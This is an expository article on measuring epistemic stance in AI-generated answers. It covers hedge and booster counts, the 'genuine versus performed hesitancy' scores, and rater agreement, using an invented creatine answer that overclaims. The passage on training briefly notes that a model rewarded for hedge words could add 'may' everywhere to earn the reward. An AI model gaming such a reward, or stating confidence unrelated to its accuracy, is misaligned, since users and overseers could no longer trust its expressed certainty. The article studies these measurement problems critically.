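# Measuring epistemic stance in AI-generated answers from features of the text

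## What is epistemic stance, and what would a score of it measure?

Epistemic stance is how a text presents the standing of its own claims: how certain they are, whose view they are, how broadly they apply and where they stop holding. "The bridge is closed", "the bridge may be closed" and "police say the bridge is closed" take different stances towards the same claim. Linguists have long studied such differences in human writing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about medicine, law and science, and researchers have begun to measure epistemic stance in the text they produce. Some researchers count words, while others have readers or another model judge the text. All of these methods produce a score, but it is harder to establish what the score measures, and there are at least four candidates.

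### The linguistic vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary for describing stance comes from the study of academic prose. In *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words in total, for 320 expressions that might signal a writer's position. He also interviewed academics about their own habits. He sorts stance devices into hedges, boosters, attitude markers and self-mention. Attitude markers such as "unfortunately" convey feeling more than knowledge, so they matter less here.

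A *hedge* weakens commitment to a claim, as in "the drug might help". A *booster* strengthens it, as in "the drug clearly helps". Both are part of *epistemic modality*, the means a language has for saying how likely or how well known something is. English often does this with modal verbs, as in "she must be home by now", where "must" signals a confident inference. Hedges and boosters also have social uses. According to Hyland, writers hedge to leave colleagues room to disagree, and they can use boosters to claim solidarity with them. One sociologist told him of wanting to sound strong and committed even when uncertain, so human writers, too, can sound more confident than they are.

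An *evidential* marks the source of a claim, as "reportedly" does in "reportedly, the drug helps". English speakers can leave the source out, but about a quarter of the world's languages have some grammatical form for it. In Turkish, *geldi* means "came", while *gelmiş* adds that the speaker knows of it only indirectly. Linguists disagree about whether evidentials are a branch of epistemic modality or a separate system. It is safer to score the two separately, because a writer can give a source, as in "the trial found an effect", without showing how far they believe the claim. Hyland uses "evidentiality" differently, to mean a writer's expressed commitment to a claim's reliability. *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge* (Hyland, 2008) still counts how writers came by their information as part of stance.

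*Attribution*, which is closely related to the evidential, shows whose view a claim is. A writer can attribute a claim to himself ("in my view, the drug helps") or to others ("experts argue that the drug helps"). *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) uses this contrast to study language models. The phrase "I think" is hard to classify because it can serve as a hedge or as self-attribution. It signals doubt in "I think it's Tuesday", but in "I think the law is unjust" it marks the view as the writer's own, and he may hold it very firmly.

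A *scope restrictor* is a phrase that limits where a claim applies, such as "in older adults" or "at high doses". It doesn't have to express doubt. For example, "The drug helps men over 70" makes a claim about a narrow group, but states it with full confidence.

Writers can also express stance without special words, and a word list will miss it when they do. Hyland points out that when a writer declines to draw an obvious conclusion, colleagues may read the absence as significant.

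### A short answer with several stances in it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether creatine, a supplement best known from sport, is good for the ageing brain. Here is an invented reply:

> Creatine may improve memory in older adults. Most trials were small. Everyone over 60 should take 5 g a day.

The first sentence contains a hedge ("may") and a scope restrictor ("in older adults"). The second states a limit of the evidence without hedging, because the writer is sure that the trials were small. The third makes a strong recommendation without a booster, a source or "I believe". Its force comes from "everyone", "should" and the exact dose. The first two sentences don't justify moving from a possible benefit to advice for a whole age group.

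Simply counting hedges and boosters misses most of this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes typical word lists, with hedges such as "may", "perhaps" and "unclear" and seven boosters, including "clearly" and "absolutely". The creatine answer contains one hedge and no boosters from these lists. It looks cautious by that count, even though it ends by telling everyone over 60 what to take.

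### Four things a stance score could be about

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) distinguishes the uncertainty markers in a model's words, the decisiveness people perceive in them, the model's internal confidence, and the accuracy of the answer. A similar division works for stance scores if we replace accuracy with the certainty that the evidence warrants, because a claim based on weak evidence can turn out true by luck.

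**The commitment encoded in the words** is what the sentences commit a writer to by their ordinary meaning, whoever reads them. In the creatine answer, it is weak at the start and strong at the end. A single score for the whole reply has to pick one or average the two, and the average would not describe any sentence in the reply.

**The certainty readers perceive.** How certain an answer seems depends partly on who reads it. If an answer includes both "5 g a day" and "most trials were small," someone looking for instructions may remember little besides the dose and think the answer is confident, while a physician may focus on the small trials and discount the rest. Measuring perceived certainty requires asking readers, and they may well disagree.

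**The model's internal confidence** can't be observed directly from the words or from readers' impressions. Liu and Cohan estimate it by sampling. They ask the model the same question several more times and use a second model to check whether each new answer contradicts a given sentence of the original. The confidence in that sentence is one minus the share of new answers that contradict it. If one of ten new answers contradicted the advice to take 5 g a day, the model's confidence in that advice would be 0.9. The hedged opening could also score 0.9, but that would mean the model consistently says creatine *may* help, not that it is 90 per cent confident that creatine helps.

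A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case its hedges would be informative to anyone who learned how it uses them. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets by computing the average internal confidence behind each marker. Within one task, the averages held up fairly well. When the researchers applied them to a different task, the error grew for every model, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models' markers seemed to stay in much the same order of confidence across tasks, but a good part of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. With unhedged sentences left out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Models' use of hedges is therefore roughly consistent at best, and a hedge count is a poor measure of internal confidence.

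Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models report with confidence computed from their output probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence, and their reports differed more from the computed figures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model first answered and rated its confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. After statistical adjustment, the reported confidence was still related to that decision but almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Calibrated output probabilities were more closely related to correctness. Both experiments concern confidence reports rather than the wording of ordinary answers, so they bear on stance only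 indirectly. They do suggest that "internal confidence" may refer to more than one quantity.

Judging **the certainty the evidence warrants** requires going beyond the text and reading the trials. The claim "May improve memory in older adults" has a respectable source. *Effects of creatine supplementation on memory in healthy individuals*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier trials), found an improvement of 0.88 standard deviations in people aged 66 to 76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.55) and practically none in the young. But the result for older people rests on very little evidence. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, a report of a randomised trial, notes that only two of the pooled studies had elderly participants, 25 in one and 32 in the other, and that only one of the two found an effect.

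*Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging* describes a more favourable result. A pooled analysis of 16 trials with 492 participants, about 31 per trial, found a modest gain in memory, on evidence rated as moderate. The small average trial size supports the claim that "most trials were small". But the benefits were clearest at ages 18 to 60, which fits poorly with the restriction "in older adults".

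The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was less convinced by the evidence. A creatine manufacturer had applied to use the claim, quoted in the EU regulation on EUR-Lex, that daily creatine "can contribute to improved cognitive function". EFSA's *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* concludes that the data do not establish cause and effect, and rates the evidence for a mechanism as weak. The rejected wording already included the hedge "can contribute", but a hedged claim can still be stronger than its evidence.

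The invented answer's recommendation of 5 g is its least supported claim. According to NutraIngredients' *Stakeholders react to EFSA's health claim rejection of creatine for cognitive function* (2024), the panel noted short-term effects on working memory at 20 g a day, and none when people took 5 g a day for six weeks. *Creatine and cognitive function* notes that the evidence doesn't refute the idea that creatine helps, but falls short of the standard that strong claims require. A regulator and a hopeful clinician could set that standard differently, so warranted certainty is not a fixed number either. But under any of these standards, the answer's opening sentence is defensible and its closing sentence is not.

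The same twenty words could therefore count as cautious on a word list, sound confident to a reader who wants instructions, score 0.9 on repeated sampling, and be much stronger than the evidence supports. These results would not contradict one another, because each measures a different property. Measuring one of them and reporting it as another is a mistake.

### Why anyone wants the number

One use of such a score is to compare models. Liu and Ren gave eight models the same 104 questions and claims, each phrased five ways. One phrasing asked what experts generally hold, and another asked for the model's personal position. They scored how far each model changed its manner of answering to suit the request. An open-weight model of moderate size matched the strongest proprietary systems, and one company's flagship scored lower than its lightweight model. Liu and Ren warn against treating a higher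 score as always better. The score measures a tendency to adapt, and how much adaptation is desirable depends on the question.

Auditors want to know whether particular answers claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for conclusions that the summaries had broadened, including descriptive findings turned into advice, as in the last sentence of the creatine answer. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for those by human experts. The study judged summaries against the original texts and did not assess whether the original scientists had claimed too much, so it measured faithfulness to a source rather than warranted certainty in the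 full sense.

Finally, developers can train models on such scores. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes a line of work that teaches models to put their confidence and uncertainty into words, and objects that existing research does not separate performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy. The distinction matters in training because a model rewarded for hedge words can get the reward by adding "may" to every claim, whether or not it is uncertain. Liu and Ren concede that their own simplest measure has this weakness, since adding "I think" to an answer takes no effort.

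### Reliable, valid, confounded

Whether a score can support any of these uses is a measurement question, and answering it requires two terms. A *surface feature* is anything observable in the text, such as a word, a phrase, a type of sentence, or the text's length. A *construct* is the attribute a score is meant to reflect, which nobody can observe directly. The word "may" is a surface feature, while encoded commitment and perceived certainty are constructs.

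A measure has *reliability* if repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. A reliable measure can still be wrong. For example, a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy can give the same wrong weight every time. A program that counts hedges is perfectly reliable in this sense, because it will find one hedge in the creatine answer every time it runs, but that agreement is no evidence that the count measures caution.

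*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The owner of a bathroom scale can check it against a known weight, but stance has no such reference standard, so researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence. Validity also depends on the interpretation of a score as much as on the instrument. Fixing an inaccurate scale, for example, would not make weight a measure of fitness. Liu and Ren found a similar problem with measuring stance, since the frequency of phrases like "I think" could change substantially in their results while the stance of the answers stayed the same.

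Researchers can even use one feature to measure two different constructs. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) instructs a *model judge*, a language model prompted to score text, to award up to four points for hedging, with sample expressions that include "might", "it depends" and "most". These points count towards conversational receptiveness, on the theory that a softened claim makes the other person less inclined to argue. A researcher interested in certainty could count many of the same words. A reader could not tell from the total alone which construct it measured, or whether it measured either.

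A *confound* is a second variable that can produce a difference in scores without any difference in the construct. Someone who weighs himself in boots in January and barefoot in July will seem to have lost weight even if he hasn't. For stance scores, the obvious confound is length, since a longer answer has more room for hedges.

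## What can be learned by counting hedges and other markers?

The easiest way to score stance is to have a program count the hedges and boosters on a list. The program processes millions of words quickly, and anyone who has the list can repeat the count exactly. Linguists were annotating and detecting hedges in biology papers more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and much of what they learned about the method's weaknesses still applies.

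### From a word list to a score

Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva published one such list and its rules in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four language models judge 2,939 personal disputes posted on Reddit and explain each verdict in a paragraph. One aim was to see whether the models sounded more or less confident when the same dispute was reworded.

The twelve hedges counted are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". The seven boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". Three cautious-sounding words that the models used often, "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", were dropped from the list because a hand check of 200 occurrences found none used as a hedge. About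 two thirds were plain verdicts, such as "your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were remarks like "it's reasonable to feel upset". "Should" was also dropped because in these texts it expresses obligation more than doubt.

Next, the program looks for whole words and ignores capital letters. Matching whole words keeps it from finding "may" inside "maybe". It then throws out any match that has a negation ("not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor") among the three words just before it, so "not clearly wrong" does not count as a booster. The last step turns the counts into a rate:

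net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

A positive score means assertive wording and a negative one means tentative wording. The program skips texts of fewer than 20 words because a single match would change their score too much.

The invented creatine answer says that creatine may improve memory in older adults, that most trials were small, and that everyone over 60 should take 5 g a day. It has 20 words, the minimum for scoring, and it scores −5 because it contains one hedge and no boosters. If the writer had typed "5g" without the space, the program would have counted 19 words and skipped the answer.

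Five hedges per 100 words is a lot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted hedges in the written deliberations of three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The model that hedged most, QwQ-32B, averaged 3.91 per 100 words, so by this measure the creatine answer is more tentative than QwQ-32B's deliberations were on average. The answer's last sentence overreaches, but it affects the score only by adding nine words to the denominator, as any nine words without a hedge would.

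Some researchers divide the hedge count by the number of sentences instead of words, which here gives one hedge per three sentences. The choice matters most when the answers differ in length.

### What earlier hedge detectors found

The first programs for detecting hedges and negations used hand-written rules, and according to *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*, nobody had evaluated them on a dedicated collection of texts. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) provided one, with more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, abstracts of biology papers and nine full papers. Two linguists independently marked every word that expressed speculation or negation and the part of the sentence it applied to. A third linguist, who had written the guidelines, settled their disagreements.

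Vincze and colleagues measured the agreement between the two annotators with the F-measure, which hedge-detection studies use heavily. It is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of a person's or program's marks that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct marks that the person or program found, so it is low if either of them is low. With one linguist's marks treated as correct, agreement on hedge words was 84.0 out of 100 for the radiology reports, 79.1 for the abstracts and 77.6 for the full papers. Agreement on exactly which words a hedge applied to was only 62.5 in the full papers. Some of the disagreement came from inexperience, since the annotator who was more used to scientific texts matched the third linguist's decisions on hedge words in full papers at 90.8, and the other at 81.5. Still, the annotators disagreed despite being linguists with written guidelines and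 regular meetings, and marking hedge words is a much narrower task than judging how confident a text is.

The same word could also be a hedge in one kind of text and not in another. In radiology reports, "or" expressed uncertainty 98 per cent of the time, as in a diagnosis of "viral or reactive airways disease", but in biology abstracts it did so less than 9 per cent of the time. Counting "or" as a hedge would therefore work well for radiology reports but produce mostly false matches in biology abstracts.

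Two years later, 23 teams entered a hedge-detection competition, described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010). They built systems to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and in Wikipedia. The best F-measure was 86.4 on biology and 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the top system missed about half of the uncertain sentences. Picking out the exact hedging phrase was harder, with best scores of 81.3 for biology and 36.5 for Wikipedia. A further task, on biology papers alone, required both the phrase and the exact stretch of text it applied to, and the best score was 57.3.

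Wikipedia was harder partly because its cues vary so much. Its editors object to "weasel words", vague wording that offers an opinion without backing or a named source, such as "some people claim". Almost any phrase can do that. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) points out that the marked cues include "some of schumann's best choral writing", which no one would think to list in advance.

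The biology annotators also marked claims that the writer had left open, while the Wikipedia annotators marked claims that lacked support. "Clearly" is a typical Wikipedia cue for an *uncertain* sentence because it suggests to an encyclopedia editor that the writer has no source. On the moral-judgment list, the same word is a booster and raises the confidence score. Each choice suits its purpose, but a researcher who used the Wikipedia list to measure confidence would count some boosters as hedges.

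The creatine answer shows how much depends on the list. On the moral-judgment list it has one hedge, or 5 per 100 words. The biology guidelines also give "should" as a typical cue, which makes 10 per 100. The Wikipedia guidelines add "most" and "everyone", which makes 20, and two of the four matches fall in the sentence that tells everyone over 60 what to take. So the list for unsupported claims does catch the overreaching sentence, but a program using it would label that sentence uncertain, which is the last thing it sounds. (The human annotators judged each word in context and would not necessarily have marked all four.)

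Training on one domain can still help in another. After fixing a bug, one team raised its Wikipedia score from 47.0 to 58.7 by also training its system on the biology texts. Later systems have moved away from fixed lists. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk (2024) trained a neural network on words and their parts of speech and reports a new top score on the Wikipedia texts. Katerenchuk also warns that typical hedge phrases depend on context and don't always signal uncertainty.

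### How a matching program goes wrong

Words counted as hedges can have other meanings. "Creatine may help" expresses doubt, but "you may take it with food" gives permission, and "creatine may cause nausea" can be a confident statement that it makes some people feel sick. Because the moral-judgment program ignores capitals, it would also count the month in "the trial ended in May" as a hedge. "Could" can report an ability, as in "before the trial she could lift 40 kg". The entry for words beginning with "appear" also matches "appearance", so a model that writes "he mocked her appearance", as it might when discussing a Reddit dispute, is scored as more tentative. Vincze and colleagues found "appear" used literally in a biology paper, in which larvae "appear" two days after their siblings.

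Part-of-speech information would remove the month "May" and the noun "appearance", but it would not separate permission from possibility, because "may" is a modal verb in both senses. The frequency of such false matches in the moral-judgment data is unknown, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva published hand-check figures only for words they had left out.

The rule for negation makes mistakes in both directions. In "it's not cheap but may help", the word "not" falls within three words of "may", so the program discards a real hedge. In "this does not on its own clearly prove harm", "not" is four words from "clearly", so the program counts "clearly" as a booster. Even when the rule works, it only removes the marker from the count, so "not clearly harmful" scores zero although it is fairly cautious. Negation can also create a hedge without any word on the list, as in the radiologist's phrase "cannot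 be completely excluded", an example from BioScope.

A hedge may also express somebody else's uncertainty rather than the writer's. In "Some doctors say creatine may help, but they are wrong", the hedge is the doctors', and the writer rejects their claim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not exclude quotations, reasoning that they were rare in the one-paragraph verdicts and had little effect on the averages. That was fair for their texts but would be a poor choice for medical answers, which often report what studies and guidelines say.

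A hedge can also apply to a side point. "Creatine, which may be cheaper online, prevents dementia" counts as hedged, although its main claim has no hedge. In an example from Farkas and colleagues, the subordinate clause reports something as fact and the main clause says that a question remains to be determined. A program that labels the whole sentence "uncertain" misses the fact. To avoid this, it must identify which words each hedge governs, the task on which the best system in 2010 scored 57.3.

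These errors all start from a word that is in the text, but the creatine answer shows the opposite problem, a strong claim with no marker. The 2010 competition treated every sentence without a cue as factual, so "most trials were small" and "the earth is flat" would get the same label. Counts can also miss hedges made of several words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that their list only partly captures openings such as "I'm not entirely sure, but...". The list also omits "I think", though how often a model uses that phrase is a poor guide to whether it is taking a position.

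These errors often affect some of the things a researcher compares more than others, so they can bias the comparison as well as add noise. For example, a model that often lists side effects will write "may cause nausea" more than one that doesn't, and it will look less confident for that reason alone.

### What an average can show

The moral-judgment study reduces this problem by comparing each model with itself. It subtracts the score of a model's explanation for the original dispute from the score of its explanation for the altered version. If "appearance" turns up in both, its effect largely cancels out.

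The resulting differences are small. Retelling a dispute in the third person raised net stance by 0.082 per 100 words, the largest shift in the study, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva call it substantial. The study's 164,000 explanations run to about 15 million words, or roughly 91 words each, so the shift amounts to one marker in every thirteen explanations. Net stance fell by 0.014 to 0.046 when the narrator expressed guilt, mentioned other people's criticism or admitted a pattern of such behaviour. Edits that should not matter, such as a changed detail about the weather, moved it by up to 0.025. Some of the effects the study interprets are therefore no bigger than that of an irrelevant edit.

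A difference of this size can be real across thousands of texts. It means that the models word their answers slightly more confidently when the story is in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and suggest that users will get more or less hedged advice depending on how they tell the story, but a user who reads one paragraph is unlikely to notice one marker in thirteen.

The study also gives a reason not to treat hedging as evidence of careful thought. A model judge searched the reasoning models' deliberations for places where the model seriously tested its own conclusion. QwQ-32B, which hedged the most of the three models, did this least often, in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also took sides early in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for Claude. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

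### Counting "genuine" and "performed" hesitancy

In *Saying More Than They Know*, a preprint from April 2026, Asim Bakhshi tries to build that distinction into the count by separating markers that tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of certainty from phrases that only sound thoughtful. The study covers 225 argumentative texts in three groups of 75. Experts wrote the first group for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*. Non-academic authors wrote the second for *Real Life Magazine* and Medium. The texts in both groups date from before November 2022, to exclude writing done with the help of chatbots. Four language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google wrote the third group, on questions drawn from the experts' essays.

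Bakhshi didn't match words from a list. A language model read each sentence and answered yes or no for each type of marker. There are four "genuine" types:

- modal verbs, such as "may" and "must"
- adverbs of certainty, such as "probably" and "clearly"
- phrases that restrict the basis of a claim, such as "judging by the biopsy results"
- evidentials, such as "we measured" or "the record suggests"

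The two "performed" types are phrases that call something complex without identifying where the complexity lies ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers") and phrases that refer to a perspective without specifying one ("from a certain perspective"). The distinction is meant to capture whether a text's claims have any visible grounding. It is not a scale from confident to cautious, since "clearly" and "may" both count as genuine.

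The same labelling model also marked ten rhetorical devices. The important one here is the *tricolon*, a run of three parallel items such as "parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded". Bakhshi then combines the counts. Let *r* be the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, *g* the number of genuine markers per sentence and *p* the number of performed markers per sentence. The two main scores are:

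form-meaning divergence = *r* × *p* ÷ (*g* + 1)

genuine-to-performed ratio = *g* ÷ (*p* + 1)

Divergence should rise with elaborate rhetoric and performed hesitancy, and fall with genuine grounding. The ratio leaves out rhetoric and compares markers of performed hesitancy with markers of genuine grounding. Adding 1 to each denominator prevents division by zero.

The table below gives group means from Bakhshi. The rows marked with an asterisk are calculations from those means.

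| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per text | 92.8 | 96.7 | 104.7 |
| Genuine markers per sentence (*g*) | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence (*p*) | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Plain *g* ÷ *p* * | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
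| Tricolons per 100 sentences * | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The models used performed markers about twice as often as either human group, and the two human groups used them at almost the same rate. Bakhshi takes this as a sign that performed hesitancy is typical of language models and not of inexpert writing. The models also used many more tricolons than the experts and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. They ended 24 per cent of their texts on an open question, compared with under 3 per cent for the experts.

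Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models and argues that the pattern holds for language models in general. The evidence for this is thin because the groups had only 12 to 31 texts each, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. The count would also work poorly for screening single texts, a use Bakhshi proposes for the framework. If the scores were normally distributed, the reported difference in performed markers would mean that a random model text scores higher than a random expert text only about seven times in ten.

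### Checking the formulas

The genuine-to-performed ratio is *g* ÷ (*p* + 1), where *g* and *p* are the numbers of genuine and performed markers per sentence. It can therefore be below 1 even when genuine markers are more common. Bakhshi reads a ratio above 1 as meaning that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, and a ratio below 1 as the reverse. But the ratio exceeds 1 only if genuine markers outnumber performed ones by more than one per sentence on average. All three groups average below 0.3, which on Bakhshi's reading would mean that performed markers dominate everywhere, yet genuine markers are at least twice as common in each group.

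The added 1 is also much larger than *p* itself. Performed markers are so rare that *p* + 1 ranges only from 1.057 to 1.114. Dividing by it barely changes *g*, so the published ratio is close to a plain count of genuine markers. Dividing *g* by *p* directly gives about 5.0 for the experts, 3.1 for the non-experts and 2.1 for the models. The experts still come first, but the models drop from second place to last. In the published ratio, the gap between models and non-experts was not statistically significant (p-value = 0.055).

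These figures are ratios of group averages, so they only suggest what calculating a ratio for each text might show. The ratio of genuine to performed markers cannot be calculated for a text with no performed markers. The share of genuine markers among all markers, *g* ÷ (*g* + *p*), can be calculated for any text with at least one marker. Based on the group means, this share is 83 per cent for experts, 76 per cent for non-experts and 68 per cent for models.

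The divergence score has a similar weakness. Genuine grounding, *g*, is supposed to lower the score through the denominator, *g* + 1, but at these densities it has little effect. The denominator is 1.283 for experts, 1.182 for non-experts and 1.242 for models, a spread of less than 10 per cent. The score therefore depends mostly on its numerator, which is rhetoric multiplied by performed hesitancy.

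Rhetoric doesn't seem to account for much of the gap either, although Bakhshi attributes the models' higher divergence partly to greater rhetorical intensity. The combined rate of tricolons, rhetorical questions and mid-argument self-corrections is about 10 per 100 sentences for the experts, 11 for the non-experts and 9 for the models. The models use more tricolons but fewer rhetorical questions, and these differences roughly cancel out. Bakhshi reports no significant differences for the other seven devices. The models' average divergence is 1.9 times the experts', and their rate of performed markers is 2.0 times the experts', so the composite score seems to add little to the count of performed markers.

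Because the formula multiplies by *p*, any text without performed markers scores exactly zero, however much it overclaims. The creatine answer is one such text. Its genuine-to-performed ratio is 0.33, from one "may" in three sentences, which is better than the average expert essay's. More awkwardly, the preprint's own example of overclaiming also has a divergence of zero. Bakhshi's invented sentence begins "Without question", lists three kinds of damage that lack of sleep does to the mind, and calls the consequences profound, but it contains no gesture at complexity or perspective, so *p* is zero.

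The tricolon result needs a smaller correction, because Bakhshi reports tricolons per text and the models' texts have about 13 per cent more sentences than the experts'. Per sentence, the models' rate is still clearly higher, at 1.7 times the experts' instead of 1.9 times.

### Does the form of a phrase show whether the doubt is genuine?

Bakhshi acknowledges that the study did not fully check the labelling model against human coders, and so has no estimate of how often people would agree that a given phrase is "performed". Even trained linguists agreed only moderately well on hedge words in BioScope, and deciding whether a phrase is "performed" is a subtler judgement.

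The prompt is another difficulty because it instructed the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks that this raised the models' use of genuine markers and probably reduced their performed hesitancy, so that ordinary chatbot text would look worse. An increase in performed hesitancy is at least as plausible. A model that has to discuss uncertainty in an essay on free will may well write "there are no easy answers" or end on an open question. Having the models answer the same questions without the instruction would show which effect is stronger.

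Even with perfect labelling and a neutral prompt, the meaning of the two labels would still be open to question. One of Bakhshi's examples of performed hesitancy is "It depends on how one defines causation." The sentence is empty if the writer stops there, but it is a useful introduction if a philosopher goes on to give two definitions and show that they lead to different answers. The labelling model treats each sentence separately, so the formula would count a performed marker in both cases.

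The "genuine" label has the opposite problem. An example of a genuine marker is "We measured a 0.3 mg deviation across all trials." This sentence reports evidence if a chemist writes it and is a fabrication if it comes from a chatbot that has never measured anything, but both would earn the same credit.

Bakhshi anticipates some of this, writing in the preprint that the framework measures only surface markers that a program can detect, and that the underlying states of knowledge remain a matter for close reading. That limit is reasonable, and the distinction is still useful within it. Whoever the writer is and whatever they believe, "Judging by the biopsy results" gives readers something to check and "deeply nuanced" does not. But "genuine", "performed" and "miscalibration" refer to underlying states that the counts don't measure, so "specified" and "unspecified" would fit better. The main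 result would then be that, when told to engage with uncertainty, these models produced about twice as many unspecified hedges per sentence as the human essayists.

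## Do human raters and model judges agree on how certain a text sounds?

Because marker counts miss so much, many researchers ask people or a model judge to rate how certain a text sounds. These ratings are useful only if different raters give the same text similar scores, but raters often disagree about certainty.

### How closely do people agree?

Studies of certainty often report agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*. It compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree if their ratings had nothing to do with the texts:

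alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For numerical ratings, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings.

Suppose two people rate three answers from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain). They give the first answer 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 4 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. We get the chance figure by pooling all six ratings and averaging the squared difference over every possible pair, which gives 2.93. Alpha is 1 − 0.67 ÷ 2.93, or 0.77.

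If both people had given the third answer a 2, they would have disagreed as much as before, but the pooled ratings would have been closer together. The disagreement expected by chance would then fall to 0.80, and alpha would fall to 0.17. A low alpha can therefore mean that people read the texts differently, or that the texts hardly differ in how certain they sound.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues showed people two versions of the same claim and asked which sounded more confident. Agreement between raters (alpha) was about 0.25. They also give agreement figures for two earlier studies. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens had annotators rate six aspects of certainty in scientific findings, and average alpha reached 0.57 after several rounds of annotation. In *Understanding Fine-Grained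 Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Amelie Wuehrl and colleagues asked for a single certainty rating from 1 to 4, and the average rank correlation between raters was 0.44. Belem and colleagues consider their result consistent with Wuehrl's and with Victoria Rubin's early study, *Stating with Certainty or Stating with Doubt* (2007).

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure. Three expert coders and eleven others rated how assertive 800 texts sounded, and a typical coder's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average score. This isn't comparable with the other figures. If the average includes the coder's own score, some of the correlation is automatic, and two coders who rated at random would each correlate at 0.71 with their own average. A correlation of 0.7 would then mean that any two coders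 correlate at about 0.45 if fourteen rated each text, or about 0.24 if three did.

### Careless ratings and real differences

Some disagreement comes from raters who don't pay attention, and researchers are right to remove it. But attentive raters can also disagree, and their disagreement reflects how the text sounds.

The largest set of ratings comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had four language models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of these answers and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it was true. Each batch of 100 answers also contained five that experts had already rated, and the researchers rejected the whole batch if a worker's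 ratings strayed too far from the experts'. This left 50,000 ratings, five per answer.

Some of these were still plainly careless. Workers were supposed to give refusals a 0, but some gave them 100. Tao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of ratings at each confidence level for the workers who consistently gave refusals a 0. They then discarded every rating, by any worker, more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. That left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. Only 1,622 of the 10,000 answers still had the three ratings required for the final test set.

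This filter doesn't distinguish careless ratings from unusual readings. If ratings follow a normal distribution, about a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean even when every rater is paying attention. Tao and colleagues say that 30 and 70 would both be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple", but a filter this narrow could easily remove one or both. The confidence levels also come from the instructions given to the models that wrote the answers. If a model was told to sound unsure and didn't, the workers who noticed were the most likely to have their ratings removed. The remaining answers are a useful collection of clear cases, but they make people seem to agree more than they do.

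Asking the same people to rate the same texts again some weeks later would better separate careless raters from those who interpret the wording differently. A careless rater will often contradict their earlier ratings, whereas someone who takes "I believe" to be weak will give it a low rating both times.

A likely reason for the low alpha in Belem and colleagues is that many of their pairs barely differed, as in the second version of the worked example. In a separate check, three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs. Their Fleiss' kappa, a similar agreement statistic for categories, was about 0.74 where someone had deliberately raised or lowered the certainty, and about 0.22 where the certainty was supposed to be the same. Carelessness probably mattered less, because the researchers admitted only people who had matched the majority's choice on at least four of five practice items, and then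 excluded nine of 138 for inattention or suspicious answers.

### What averaging buys

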